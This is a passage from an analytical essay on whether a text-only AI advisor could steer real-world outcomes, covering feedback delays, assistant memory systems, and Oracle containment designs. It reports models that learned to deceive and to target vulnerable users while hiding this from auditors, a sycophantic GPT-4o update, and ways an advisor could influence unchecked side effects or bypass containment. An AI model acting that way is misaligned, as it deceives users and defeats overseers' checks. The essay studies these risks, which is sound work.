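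Governments had the same difficulty in 2020. The United Kingdom advised people to avoid pubs and theatres on 16 March, announced a full lockdown on 23 March and put it into force on 26 March. Casella estimates that the advice took about ten days to show in the case numbers, so the government had to decide on the lockdown before it could see what the advice had achieved. China locked down the region around Wuhan one day after the city itself, and Casella couldn't separate the effects of the two lockdowns. In France, growth slowed well before the effects of lockdown could appear. Casella suggests that the news from Italy may have frightened people.

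Comparing many countries still gave imprecise estimates of how well each measure worked. Casella cites a study of 11 European countries which estimated that lockdowns halved the rate at which infected people infected others, with an uncertainty range from a 10 per cent reduction to an 80 per cent reduction. For school closures, the estimated reduction was 20 per cent, with a range from zero to 45 per cent. The estimates were imprecise partly because countries with very different habits interpreted the same measure differently.

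An advisor can make the causes easier to separate by changing one thing at a time and waiting for the result. If changes at the café take up to six weeks to show their effects, the advisor can test eight or nine a year. But an error that doubles every five days grows more than 300-fold in six weeks. Waiting to learn what works is therefore practical only where the situation is fairly stable or changes slowly.

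Comparison groups are quicker when available. A company with 20 cafés can try new prices in ten of them and keep the old ones in the rest, and a heatwave or a national strike would affect both groups. The owner of a single café can't do this, so her advisor has to work from the order of events. That requires an accurate record of what it suggested, what she did and when she did it.

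## What is lost when an advisor does not remember

A record of what an advisor suggested and what the user did is useful only if the advisor has it when the user returns. A language model on its own keeps nothing between conversations. Suppose the café owner goes back to her old prices for two weeks, then starts a new conversation to report that takings have recovered. Unless the new conversation includes information from the earlier one, the advisor has no record that she was testing the old prices or that a rival had opened next door.

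### Why correction needs a history

A chess player who takes over a game halfway through can choose a good move by looking at the board, because the position shows nearly everything that matters. Someone who takes over a hand of bridge is worse off, because she doesn't know which cards the others have already played. Under partial observability, the best action depends on the whole history of observations and actions. The agent can reduce that history to a belief state, but it still needs memory to carry that state forward.

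Suppose half the tenants in a town have leases that let them leave early on two months' notice, while the other half would owe a year's rent. In March a tenant pastes her lease into a chat and asks what it means. In September she opens a new session, says she has a job offer in another city, and asks whether to give notice. She would write the same message with either lease, so an advisor that doesn't remember the March conversation can't tell which one she has.

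An advisor that remembers the lease always gives the right answer. One that doesn't has the same message to go on in both cases. If it recommends giving notice with probability p, it is right with probability p for tenants who can leave and 1 − p for those who can't. Its overall chance of being right is

½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

whatever p is. The first session gave it one bit about the lease and the second gave it none, so a more intelligent advisor would do no better.

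An advisor that forgets what a user's lease says can ask to see it again. Forgetting does lasting damage only when the user can't supply the information again, for example if she no longer remembers what her landlord promised on the phone in March.

Memory also lets an advisor combine weak evidence. If the optimist reports three times that his project is "fine", and the errors in his reports are independent, an advisor that remembers all three lowers its estimate of the probability of failure from 0.30 to 0.11. An advisor that forgets him starts every session at 0.30 and ends it at 0.22, however many times he writes.

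An advisor may need to remember very little. One bit would have been enough in the tenant's case, but in March nobody knew which bit would matter in September. Storing the whole conversation avoids that choice, but the advisor then has to find the relevant line.

### Four places to keep a record

An advisor's history can survive in the current session, in persistent memory, in records the user keeps, or in the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its responses.

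| Store | What survives | Who can inspect or delete it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current session | Everything in the conversation, as long as it fits in what the model can read at once | The user | The model has the facts but sticks to an early guess |
| Persistent memory | Selected facts and summaries from earlier sessions | The developer and, in part, the user | It omits a fact or keeps one that is no longer true |
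| The user's own records | Whatever the user saves or remembers | The user | She loses them, or brings back only the parts she likes |
| Model weights | Patterns from a great many conversations | Nobody can simply read them; the developer can retrain the model | They change slowly, blend users together and reflect whatever the training rewarded |

### Losing the thread within a session

A model can be given every fact and still fail to combine them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split each of 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. An arithmetic problem about a boy making snowballs became five short messages. The first asked how long he would need, and the rest gave his target, his speed and the rate of melting. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

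The researchers ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarizing documents. On average, the models scored 39 per cent lower when they received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. When they received the same pieces together as a bulleted list, they kept 95 per cent of their score on the whole instruction. So splitting the instruction lost very little information, and the drop came from having to assemble the pieces over several turns.

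Laban and Hayashi repeated each conversation ten times to separate ability from reliability. The models' scores in their best runs fell by 16 per cent, while the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. The models could often still solve the problem, but not consistently. Such an advisor might give opposite advice to two users with identical facts, as happened to the two people with the same haemorrhage in the study by Bean and colleagues.

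The models tended to answer before they had all the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and build on their wrong answers. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. A model with a good belief state would have kept several possibilities open until the later messages arrived.

Reminders helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it received the full instruction at once and 59.1 when it received the instruction in pieces. Repeating all the earlier facts at every turn raised the score to 65.3, and restating them once at the end raised it to 76.6. A new session that opened with the complete list scored 90.9, probably because the long conversations contained the model's early mistakes along with the same facts. Some forgetting can evidently help an advisor if it keeps the user's facts and forgets its own bad guesses.

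All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, so the drop may be smaller in models from late 2026. But the simulated users always supplied every necessary fact eventually, and Laban and Hayashi think real conversations probably go worse.

### What the main assistants remember

Software usually gives a model persistent memory by adding text to its next conversation. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of when models should disregard old memories, sets out the simplest form:

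prompt = stored memories + the user's new message

The stored memories are short statements about the user, such as "is a vegetarian" or "runs a café". Some systems extract them after each message and others at the end of a session. Storing these statements doesn't change the model, which processes them like anything else in the conversation.

According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version of ChatGPT's memory, in April 2024, mostly saved facts when a user gave a strong cue such as "remember". A year later the company added a background process called dreaming, which reads past chats and selects what to keep. A more capable version followed in June 2026. It revises memories as time passes, so a note about a trip planned for July is later updated to say that the trip has happened.

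ChatGPT's memory can now draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the memory doesn't retain every detail, and that ChatGPT doesn't search a user's history for every response. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, but both the summary and the list of sources under a reply may be incomplete. A user can therefore get advice shaped by a remembered fact that she has no easy way to find.

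According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves separate topics during a chat, and users can read, edit and delete them. Each project has its own memory, which chats in other projects don't use. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics, so someone who consults it about an illness or a city council campaign may have to explain their situation again in each session unless they change the setting. Even then, Claude won't store a person's immigration status or criminal history, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Users on paid plans can ask Claude to search their old chats, which may recover some of what its memory leaves out.

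Gemini also refers to past chats by default, according to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. With permission, it can draw on a user's Gmail, photos and search history too.

Deleting a conversation from ChatGPT or Claude doesn't necessarily delete the memories made from it, so a user who wants to remove a fact has to look in more than one place. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Users who want no memory can choose a temporary or incognito chat. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* says incognito chats stay out of Claude's memory and training, but the company retains them for at least 30 days.

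By late 2026, forgetting everything between sessions is no longer the norm among the big assistants. Whether an advisor remembers now depends largely on settings and on what the memory system saved.

### How well the memory works

The best-known test of memory across sessions is LongMemEval (2025). A system reads a series of conversations and then answers questions about facts the user mentioned. Some questions require combining several sessions, working out dates or using a corrected fact instead of the old one, and some have no answer in the conversations. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that the published scores of memory systems range from roughly 68 to 85 per cent, depending on the system, the model and the version of the test.

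OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT recalls relevant facts about a user, follows the user's preferences and allows for the passage of time. It reports that its June 2026 memory system does better than earlier ones on all three. OpenAI ran these tests on its own examples, so outsiders should treat the results with some caution.

An advisor that recalls each fact from earlier sessions with probability 0.8 can still lack information it needs. If a recommendation depends on three of those facts and the failures are independent, the advisor has all three only 51 per cent of the time. It can ask the user for a fact it knows is missing, but it may not realize that anything is missing.

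Old facts also go out of date. Suppose a fact has two possible values, equally likely at first, and a 5 per cent chance of switching each month. After n months, an accurate note that nobody has updated is still right with probability

½ × (1 + 0.9ⁿ)

The note has an 86 per cent chance of still being correct after three months and a 64 per cent chance after a year, when it carries only about 0.06 bits of its original one bit of information. An advisor that treats a year-old note as certain could do more harm than one that has forgotten it and asks.

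Several benchmarks test how well AI systems use memory. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces Memora, in which a correct answer has to combine facts from several sessions and leave out any that later sessions have made invalid. It tests models that read the whole history and six systems that store and retrieve memories. *MemOps* (2026) treats memory as a sequence of operations and checks whether a system detects each one, carries it out and applies the result.

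These designs partly respond to weaknesses in an older test called LoCoMo, which uses conversations of up to 35 sessions. *Chronos* (2026) lists several criticisms of LoCoMo: most of its sessions fit within what a modern model can read at once, it contains technical errors, and it doesn't test whether a system detects that a fact has changed.

Models can now read so much text that elaborate storage isn't always necessary. *EngramaBench* (2026) uses 100 conversations from five invented people and 150 questions to compare two memory systems with GPT-4o reading the full history. It describes the full-history approach as surprisingly strong. With this approach, nobody has to decide in advance what will matter later, but it gets more expensive as the history grows. An advisor that saw a business's accounts and mail every day for years would probably need some way to select from them.

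Good recall can also make advice worse. *PersistBench* tests for "cross-domain leakage", in which an irrelevant memory affects an answer, such as a remembered divorce influencing advice about a supplier's contract. It also tests for sycophancy caused by memory, in which a model agrees with a user because it remembers what he thinks. An advisor needs to remember the optimist's opinion of his project, but only so that it can correct for his optimism.

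LongMemEval doesn't test whether an advisor learns patterns in how a person behaves. *Beyond Recall* points out that every answer in the benchmark is a fact somebody stated in the conversation. To steer a project over several months, an advisor needs to notice, for example, that the project's owner wrote "fine" three times before admitting he had missed a payment, and to trust his next "fine" less.

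### What users carry themselves

People could give an advisor a history long before assistants had memory features. A user can save a chat, keep a diary of what she tried, or paste last month's plan into a new conversation. These records survive a change of advisor, and she controls them completely. But she may lose them or keep only the advice that worked, and a record of only her successes gives the advisor a worse picture than no record at all.

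Developers now encourage people to move such records between companies. Google's *Make the switch* describes how a user copies a prompt from Gemini into another assistant, which summarizes her preferences, and then pastes the summary into Gemini. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* listed the feature as unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The summary is more convenient than a diary, but it is one AI's selection of what another AI should know. The user can read it before pasting, though she may not notice what it leaves out.

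### Many users, separate sessions

Each conversation with an AI assistant runs separately, and persistent memory normally connects only the sessions of one account. So even an assistant with a billion users doesn't normally combine what they tell it. If a thousand worried employees of a bank each mention that their branch is short of cash, each session includes only one of those reports.

The difference can be large. Suppose 100 residents of a town have each heard a rumour about whether its factory will close. The two outcomes are equally likely beforehand, and each rumour is right six times in ten, independently of the others. An advisor talking to one resident can be only 60 per cent sure, because one rumour provides about 0.03 bits of information. Someone who counted all 100 rumours and went with the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

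The sessions run on the same model, so they may give similar advice to people in similar situations, but no session has access to what happened in the others. An advisor could combine the residents' rumours only if the developer collected them, the residents shared an account or a workspace, or somebody published them where a connected advisor could find them. Sharing is realistic for an advisor inside one company, since its employees may all work from the same files. For the public as a whole, information from many users gets back to one model mainly through retraining.

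### Ratings as a slow shared loop

During reinforcement learning, the training process scores a model's responses and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. If users' ratings contribute to the score, the model's later behaviour depends on millions of earlier conversations. This feedback loop is slow. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year, about one every ten weeks. If each correction is based on the last known error, a ten-week delay is too long to control anything that doubles in less than about seven weeks.

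The ratings also give the loop little information about whether advice works, and much more about whether users like it at the time. If a user gives a thumbs-up to advice about her lease and it later costs her a year's rent, she is unlikely to go back and change the rating.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme ways of getting good ratings, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

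This makes the problem hard to detect, because a checker who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has about a 36 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable user. The case also shows that an advisor with no persistent memory can still use past experience through its weights. The model had never encountered a particular user and remembered no past sessions, but training on thousands of them had left it with a tactic for people like her and a way to recognise them.

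The users in that experiment were simulated, but five months after Williams and Carroll's paper, OpenAI ran into a milder form of the problem with real people. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this partly to a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

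The tests before release didn't stop the update. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because the other results were positive. By Sunday, 27 April, its staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night. The next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

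OpenAI describes a general shift in behaviour, not the selective targeting that Williams and Carroll produced. Even so, the episode supports their main worry, because ratings from real users helped push a widely used advisor toward telling people what they wanted to hear. It also shows that a shared loop can have wide effects with very little information about the world. The update changed the advice that a vast number of people received within days, although the loop included no information about what happened to their marriages, debts or illnesses. People corrected the problem through a faster loop, by looking directly at the model's behaviour.

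OpenAI says it has seen cases in which a user's stored memories increased sycophancy, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Forgetting on purpose

If memory helps an advisor to steer, a developer who fears being steered might remove that memory. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) examines a related safeguard for an Oracle, an AI that can act only by answering questions. The paper assumes that the Oracle is extremely intelligent and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, and looks for ways to make the Oracle prefer useful answers anyway.

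In one design, the Oracle chooses from a short list of permitted answers, perhaps only "yes" and "no". Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that its reward must be episodic, meaning it depends only on the next answer. An Oracle that maximized its total reward over many questions might give a series of answers that were each harmless but together led to its release.

Their other design, the counterfactual Oracle, is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer and waits to see what happens. The reward is

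R = I × S(F, o)

Here o is the Oracle's forecast and F is the true value. S is a score that is highest on average when o is the expected value of F, such as −(F − o)². I is 1 if the system hid the answer and 0 if people read it. The Oracle earns nothing when people read its answer, so it can't gain by manipulating them. It does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the difference with imaginary companies whose profits depend partly on what the Oracle predicts. When people read a forecast, a company's profit is 70 per cent of what it would have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise make 6, the counterfactual Oracle forecasts 6, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. An ordinary Oracle, rewarded for accuracy when people read its answers, would do best to forecast 10.5. That forecast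 would be exactly right, but only because publishing it would raise the profit from 6 to 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems (2021)*, which proposes a variant of the design, notes that people who ask about future risks usually want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. An Oracle rewarded for being right would instead have an incentive to make predictions that come true.

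Removing an advisor's memory makes it harder for the advisor to adjust its advice toward a distant outcome, while episodic reward removes its motive to do so. An advisor with no memory could still favour some distant outcome and word today's advice to help bring it about. One with a perfect memory but no stake in anything beyond the current answer could follow a long plan but would have no reason to. Removing memory also directly harms the user, since the advisor that forgets her lease is wrong half the time, whether or not anyone fears it.

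The main objection is that information passes from one episode to the next even when the advisor does not remember. A campaign manager who receives a good plan in April will paste it into a new session in May, with notes on what happened. Her document then serves as persistent memory. An advisor with internet access may also find its earlier suggestions in a newspaper, and text it helped write may end up in its successor's training data.

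Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss two versions of this problem. If the system hides one Oracle's answer and people then ask a second Oracle the same question, the first may take the second's influence into account, which defeats the purpose of hiding the answer. And if two Oracles each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer, the whole answer may be dangerous even if each half is safe. The Oracles don't need to communicate, because the person who reads both halves combines them.

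The objection is stronger against removing memory than against episodic reward. If an advisor gains nothing from later sessions, it has no reason to hide instructions in the campaign manager's plan, even though she will bring the plan back. But developers may struggle to keep rewards within one episode. Before a release, OpenAI examines usage patterns as well as ratings. A developer that keeps whichever version people return to most rewards effects that build up over many sessions, even if each rating concerns only one reply.

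Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend breaking a large question into small ones and checking each answer before asking the next. That is practical for a calculation or a short forecast. The campaign manager can't check in May whether April's leaflets will win votes in November, so she would have to build on answers that nobody could yet verify.

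## Plans that need little feedback

The campaign manager's advisor can't see in May what April's leaflets achieved, but the manager learns some of it from each evening's canvass returns and from volunteers who have just come in from the doorsteps. On the feedback reply, somebody has to observe and correct, but that person doesn't have to be the advisor. A confined advisor with late, vague reports and a patchy memory could still steer events if its advice led other people to make the corrections, or if it aimed at outcomes that need few corrections.

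### Contingent plans

A contingent plan specifies in advance what to do in each situation that may arise. "Raise the price to £4 on Monday" is an open-loop instruction. "Raise it to £4 on Monday, and put it back if takings are down by a tenth after a fortnight" is contingent, and anyone who can check the takings can carry it out.

A plan that needs little feedback mainly saves time. In the café's 21-day loop, the owner took ten days to notice the problem, return to the advisor and act on the answer. A plan that specified which figure to check every evening, and how to respond to it, could remove nearly all of that delay. The loop would then take about 11 days, so correction in proportion to the last known error could cope with errors that double about every eight days instead of every 15.

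But contingent plans quickly become long. If each of ten decisions can follow any of three outcomes, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible histories. A plan with 20 words for each would be about 1.2 million words long, roughly twice the length of *War and Peace*. The owner couldn't find her place in it during an argument with a supplier.

A plan is usable only if the same few responses suit most of those histories. If the right action depends only on the latest outcome, a plan with three lines covers all 59,049 histories. If it depends on the latest two outcomes, the plan needs nine lines. A doctor uses this kind of rule when telling a parent to come back if the fever lasts more than three days.

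The rule has to cover nearly every situation to work for long without the advisor. If it covers 90 per cent of situations, the chance that it covers ten decisions in a row is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With 99 per cent coverage, the chance is about 90 per cent. When the rule doesn't cover a situation, the owner has to improvise or wait for the advisor. Even with 90 per cent coverage, though, she needs the advisor for only about one decision in ten, far less often than before.

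Gaps in a plan do less harm if mistakes are easy to reverse. According to the American Economic Association's summary of Millner and Heyen's work, the relative value of short and long forecasts depends crucially on the cost of adjusting a decision. An advisor can lower that cost, for example by suggesting a lease that a business owner can end after six months. With such a lease, neither the advisor nor the owner needs to know what the street will be like in five years, although the landlord will probably charge more for the option.

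Hierarchical reinforcement learning, a method sometimes used to train AI systems on long tasks, divides the work in a similar way. A manager program sets subgoals, and a worker program chooses the actions to reach them. This makes long tasks easier because each program has fewer decisions to look ahead over. But the manager can convey its plan to the worker only through a short signal. Such rough guidance is enough for many long tasks, but it limits the worker on tasks that need quick, precise reactions, such as walking or handling objects. Likewise, a page of advice may guide a founder through a year of hiring, but it won't help much in a negotiation where the outcome depends on the wording of one reply.

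A contingent plan also fails if the user misjudges which situation she is in. The optimist who always writes "fine" will never follow the instruction "stop spending if your project is in trouble", because he won't think it is. He is more likely to follow "stop hiring if you paid either of your last two suppliers late". An advisor therefore does best to tie its instructions to facts the user can hardly misread, but many situations may have no such facts.

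*The Predictioneer's Predicament* (2020) describes how acting on a prediction gets more complicated when different agents make the prediction, decide whether to act on it, decide how to act, and carry out the action. A baseball hitter does all four alone, but a user and her advisor divide them, and her boss or husband may also have to agree. If each stage independently has a 90% chance of going right, all four will go right only about two-thirds of the time.

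### Correction that outlasts the conversation

An advisor can also help a user set up something that keeps making corrections by itself, such as a spreadsheet, a standing order or a committee that meets every month. A thermostat is a simple example, because the engineer who installs it doesn't need to know the temperature afterward.

Being on the spot can matter far more than being clever. Take a system whose errors double at each step. Even a perfect controller, if its observations are six steps old, leaves errors with a standard deviation about 74 times that of a single disturbance. Now suppose a crude rule observes the error immediately but makes only 80 per cent of the ideal correction. Doubling turns an error of 1 into 2, and the rule removes 1.6, so 0.4 remains. The standard deviation is then

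1 / √(1 − 0.4²) ≈ 1.09

times that of a single disturbance. The crude rule does nearly 70 times better than the perfect controller with old information. A confined advisor can't be on the spot, but it may be able to write the rule. One conversation could give the shopkeeper who ordered too many crates a spreadsheet that subtracts the crates already on their way, and she wouldn't make that mistake again.

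Delegated correction also helps against rivals with faster feedback. One participant in the debate over Heninger and Johnson's essay thought that such rivals could easily undo a clever intervention unless it created something that could repair itself and keep correcting toward the original aim. For example, a landlord can ignore one well-written letter more easily than a tenants' association that returns every month.

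However, the advisor has to get the rule right in advance. A spreadsheet set up to keep 100 crates in stock will go on doing so after half the shop's customers have moved away. Organisations adapt better, but they may drift from their original purpose as they do.

Some writers on AI control think such drift is unavoidable. They argue that a feedback loop can correct only the effects that it detects and can change, whereas selection acts on every effect that helps something survive. They have self-sufficient machines in mind, but the argument also applies to committees. If the members who raise money keep a committee alive, it may eventually do whatever raises money. Sceptics replied that these writers had asserted more than proved that selection would win. That seems fair, at least for organisations, because some keep to their purpose for a long time. Britain's lifeboat charity, for example,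 has been rescuing people at sea since 1824.

Software has no career or friends to protect, but someone still has to run it. Using software also makes it less clear whether the AI is only an advisor. One reader of Heninger and Johnson argued that an AI that deliberately makes things happen is an agent that happens to act by answering questions. A user who runs a simple script to reorder stock can read it and switch it off. But if the script sends her sales figures to the AI every night and carries out the reply, the AI is again getting feedback and acting on it, faster than before.

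### Who judges the results

A common objection to delegating the feedback loop is that whoever runs it judges the results by their own aims. A café owner who reverses a price rise after a bad fortnight is acting on her own idea of a good café. If the advisor has a different aim, her corrections will work against that aim.

If the advisor and the person it advises have the same aims, the objection has little force, because her judgement improves the plan by catching failures the advisor did not list. When their aims differ, she corrects the advisor's influence as she would any other error. Suppose an advisor gets a charity to spend £10,000 a year more on one project than its trustees would choose. If the trustees remove half the excess at each annual review, only about £300 a year of it is left after five reviews. Such correction protects people against an advisor with aims of its own, and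 it works better when they can observe more.

But trustees can correct only what they notice. If they judge the project by the number of meals it serves, they will reverse a change that reduces the number but may overlook a change in who supplies the food. An advisor that proposed counting meals would have influenced every later correction the trustees made. The objection is therefore strong when the advisor's aims conflict with something the trustees measure, but weak when those aims concern side effects that nobody checks.

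Barak and Edelman compare two ways a company's leaders could use a very capable AI. In their "AI advisor" model, the AI simulates the effects of decisions and makes suggestions, while people decide what to do and evaluate the results. The AI has to explain how a decision would improve something people can interpret, such as revenue or market share. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share.

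In the "AI CEO" model, the AI chooses an entire long-term strategy. Not every step makes measurable progress, no short analysis shows why the strategy is good, and it works only if the company keeps following it. The company's leaders would have to trust it blindly, like a chess player told to sacrifice her queen for reasons that depend on an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies would be useful outside games. They argue that the real world is too unpredictable for elaborate trees of moves.

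A confined advisor would find the chief executive's role especially difficult. It can't give the user a plan with 59,049 branches, and it can't be there to choose a branch each time something happens. The advisor also depends on her patience. If she has a 3 per cent chance of giving up each month, a two-year strategy has only a 48 per cent chance of reaching the end, and it may bring no benefit before then. If each step of a plan shows results, she has a reason to continue.

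Checking a plan can also be much easier than finding it. Barak and Edelman point out that undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, although humanity took thousands of years to discover it, and they expect that a complex AI could explain its reasoning to a simpler checker. Some long-term qualities can be checked early. A bridge has to stand for decades, and engineers can test its design before anyone builds it, but the campaign manager has no equivalent test for a leaflet.

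Step-by-step checks are weaker than the comparison suggests, because every step can pass while the whole plan goes wrong. An advisor might recommend one discount after another, each raising market share as promised, until the company no longer sells anything at a profit. To prevent this, its leaders would have to know in advance to check profit as well as market share.

People also sometimes pursue long plans without knowing whether they will work. A reader of the essay gave the example of Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes. Nobody could be sure the outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. But other mathematicians could check the theorems along the way, so they had some feedback before the proof was finished.

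Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible company boards would blindly trust an AI chief executive. One critic answered that an AI could find plenty of people willing to act as its public face in return for money and status. Checking can also lead to trust, since a user who has found 20 of her advisor's suggestions to be good may not check the next one, and from then on she is treating the advisor more like a chief executive.

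### Outcomes that hold themselves in place

An advisor that can't rely on anyone to keep making corrections can look for outcomes that need few of them. A reader of Heninger and Johnson said that people would ask a well-behaved AI for plans that solve their problems, not for predictions of unpredictable things, and that it would offer plans that don't depend on such predictions.

For example, a government can reduce hurricane damage decades in advance by changing the tax and insurance rules that encourage people to build holiday homes on the coast. It can do this even though nobody can forecast months ahead where a hurricane will strike. One of Heninger's critics suggested this and also listed nine ways to get a high score at pinball without predicting the ball's path, including hiring a professional, guiding the ball with magnets and gluing false numbers over the display.

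An outcome that can come about in many ways is less sensitive to any single surprise. If a town could get a new clinic by five independent routes, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. But such routes are seldom fully independent. A 30 per cent chance of a recession that would block all five lowers the figure to about 58 per cent.

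*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on AI risk, makes a similar argument from chess. A human playing against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. The page argues that, likewise, a smarter AI's actions would be harder to predict but the outcome would be easier to predict. The example shows that somebody can reach a chosen result by a path that nobody foresaw. But Stockfish sees the whole board after every move. If it had to write down its next ten moves in advance, it would probably lose to a modest club player. Chess is therefore better evidence for the feedback reply than for the claim that an advisor could steer events with little feedback.

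Attractors need less feedback than chess does. As Kawan found, a controller that has brought a system close enough to an attractor needs no further information to keep it there. A simple equation shows both the benefit and the cost:

rate of change of x = x − x³

The system settles at 1 if x starts above zero and at −1 if x starts below zero. When x is −0.01, a nudge of 0.02 makes the system settle at 1 instead of −1. When x is −1, the same nudge has no lasting effect, because x slides back. Once x has settled at 1, no single disturbance smaller than 1 can push it below zero.

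The side of the road a country drives on is an attractor of this kind, because drivers who stray meet oncoming traffic and soon move back. Switching sides is also very hard. Sweden moved from the left to the right in 1967 after years of preparation, and its government kept most traffic off the roads on the night of the change. An advisor could not have brought about this switch by persuading drivers one at a time.

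The same critic of the pinball example argued that unstable systems are so sensitive where they cross between attractors that they must be insensitive elsewhere, so a controller can concentrate on the crossings. This is true of the equation, but nobody has shown it for societies. Concentrating on crossings also makes timing very important, because a system near a crossing soon leaves it. If a company's chairman resigns on Monday and the board chooses a successor on Wednesday, an advisor that hears about it on Friday has missed its chance. A contingent plan could help if the advisor had already told its user whom to call when the chairman left.

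Attractors may also limit how long persuasion lasts. Another participant in the debate suggested that if an AI couldn't change somebody's state of mind lastingly and had to keep intervening, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to clear its influence. But some beliefs seem to sustain themselves. Somebody who has joined a close-knit group hears its views from friends every day, so the AI wouldn't need to keep advising them.

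A long-term plan can also target slow processes, because they constrain fast ones. Someone planning a trip to Paris has to book a flight and a hotel but doesn't have to plan her walk down the airport escalator. A planner can treat processes much faster than the one of interest as already settled and much slower ones as fixed. The plan can therefore start with something slow, such as a law or a railway line, and leave the faster details until later. A critic of Barak and Edelman argued from this that there is plenty of room for long-term planning. The critic added that wealth and technology have kept growing for a long time without settling, so the distant future isn't just random variation around a fixed average.

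The defence is that such trends have a predictable part, which a simple rule captures about as well as anything could, and a chaotic part, which is noise in the long run. This may well be right about forecasting. But steering means changing the trend, and a slow trend gives an advisor plenty of time to do that. If an error takes five years to double, the café's three-week delay is about a hundredth of a doubling time, far inside the safety margin that Casella applied to epidemics.

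But slow processes leave a lot undecided. A zoning plan determines where cafés may open but not which ones survive. Fast events can also overturn slow arrangements. For example, a fire in one crowded building can lead a country to rewrite its safety laws.

The definition of steering also creates a problem for all insensitive targets, because an outcome that would happen on nearly every path leaves the advisor little to change. If a town has a 95 per cent chance of getting its clinic anyway, even the best advice can add at most five percentage points. The advisor needs an outcome that is unlikely without its advice but stable once people have followed it. Such outcomes exist, but they are much rarer than outcomes that are merely stable.

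### Whether nudges are enough

One writer on AI risk argues that no one could keep a complex world on course with small interventions, and uses Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories to explain why. In the stories, Hari Seldon invents psychohistory, a science that predicts the course of whole societies. He sets up a small settlement at the edge of the galaxy, and social and political forces keep strengthening it until it can replace a declining empire. The main threat to his plan is the Mule, one extraordinary person whom his mathematics didn't account for.

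The writer thinks a real AI would be in a much worse position than Seldon. Unpredictable events don't average out in the real world as they do in Asimov's, so even excellent models would keep being wrong in important ways. The AI would face countless disruptors, large and small, rather than a single Mule. Gentle interventions wouldn't keep events on a predictable course, and forceful ones would have even larger unintended effects.

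A commenter replied that chaos is guaranteed but also bounded. Nobody can predict New York's weather a month ahead, but it probably won't include a tornado and almost certainly won't include 500 at once. People can therefore construct buildings that withstand almost any weather for a very long time. The commenter thought a very capable AI could build its own systems to the same standard and so keep broad control.

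This reply works better for an AI with factories than for one that gives advice. The commenter was defending the picture of an AI as a puppet-master that directly controls robots and machines, but conceded that the AI's rise to that position might depend on nudges and would be harder to predict. The writer answered that the crucial difference between a puppet-master and Seldon is how much of the world each controls directly, rather than how chaotic the world is. By that standard, a confined advisor very closely resembles Seldon.

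An architect only supplies drawings, but the building that others construct from them can withstand storms she never predicted. An advisor's plans can work the same way when people know roughly how bad things can get and have the resources for a margin of safety, like the client with six months' expenses in the bank. This is less reliable for a new technology or political movement, because there is no long record of extremes to design for. The writer doubted that chaos stays within narrow bounds when an AI introduces new technology that changes the world around it, and the commenter's weather example doesn't address that doubt.

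Even in Asimov's stories, Seldon's plan needs more than nudges. A hidden group called the Second Foundation watches over the plan and repairs it when events go wrong.

### Asking to see more

A confined advisor may do best to improve its view of events before it tries to change them. It can start without any new access by asking the café owner to type the day's takings into the chat every evening, which gives it a regular measurement instead of occasional complaints. It can also ask her to connect the till, her mailbox or her accounts, which would make it a connected advisor.

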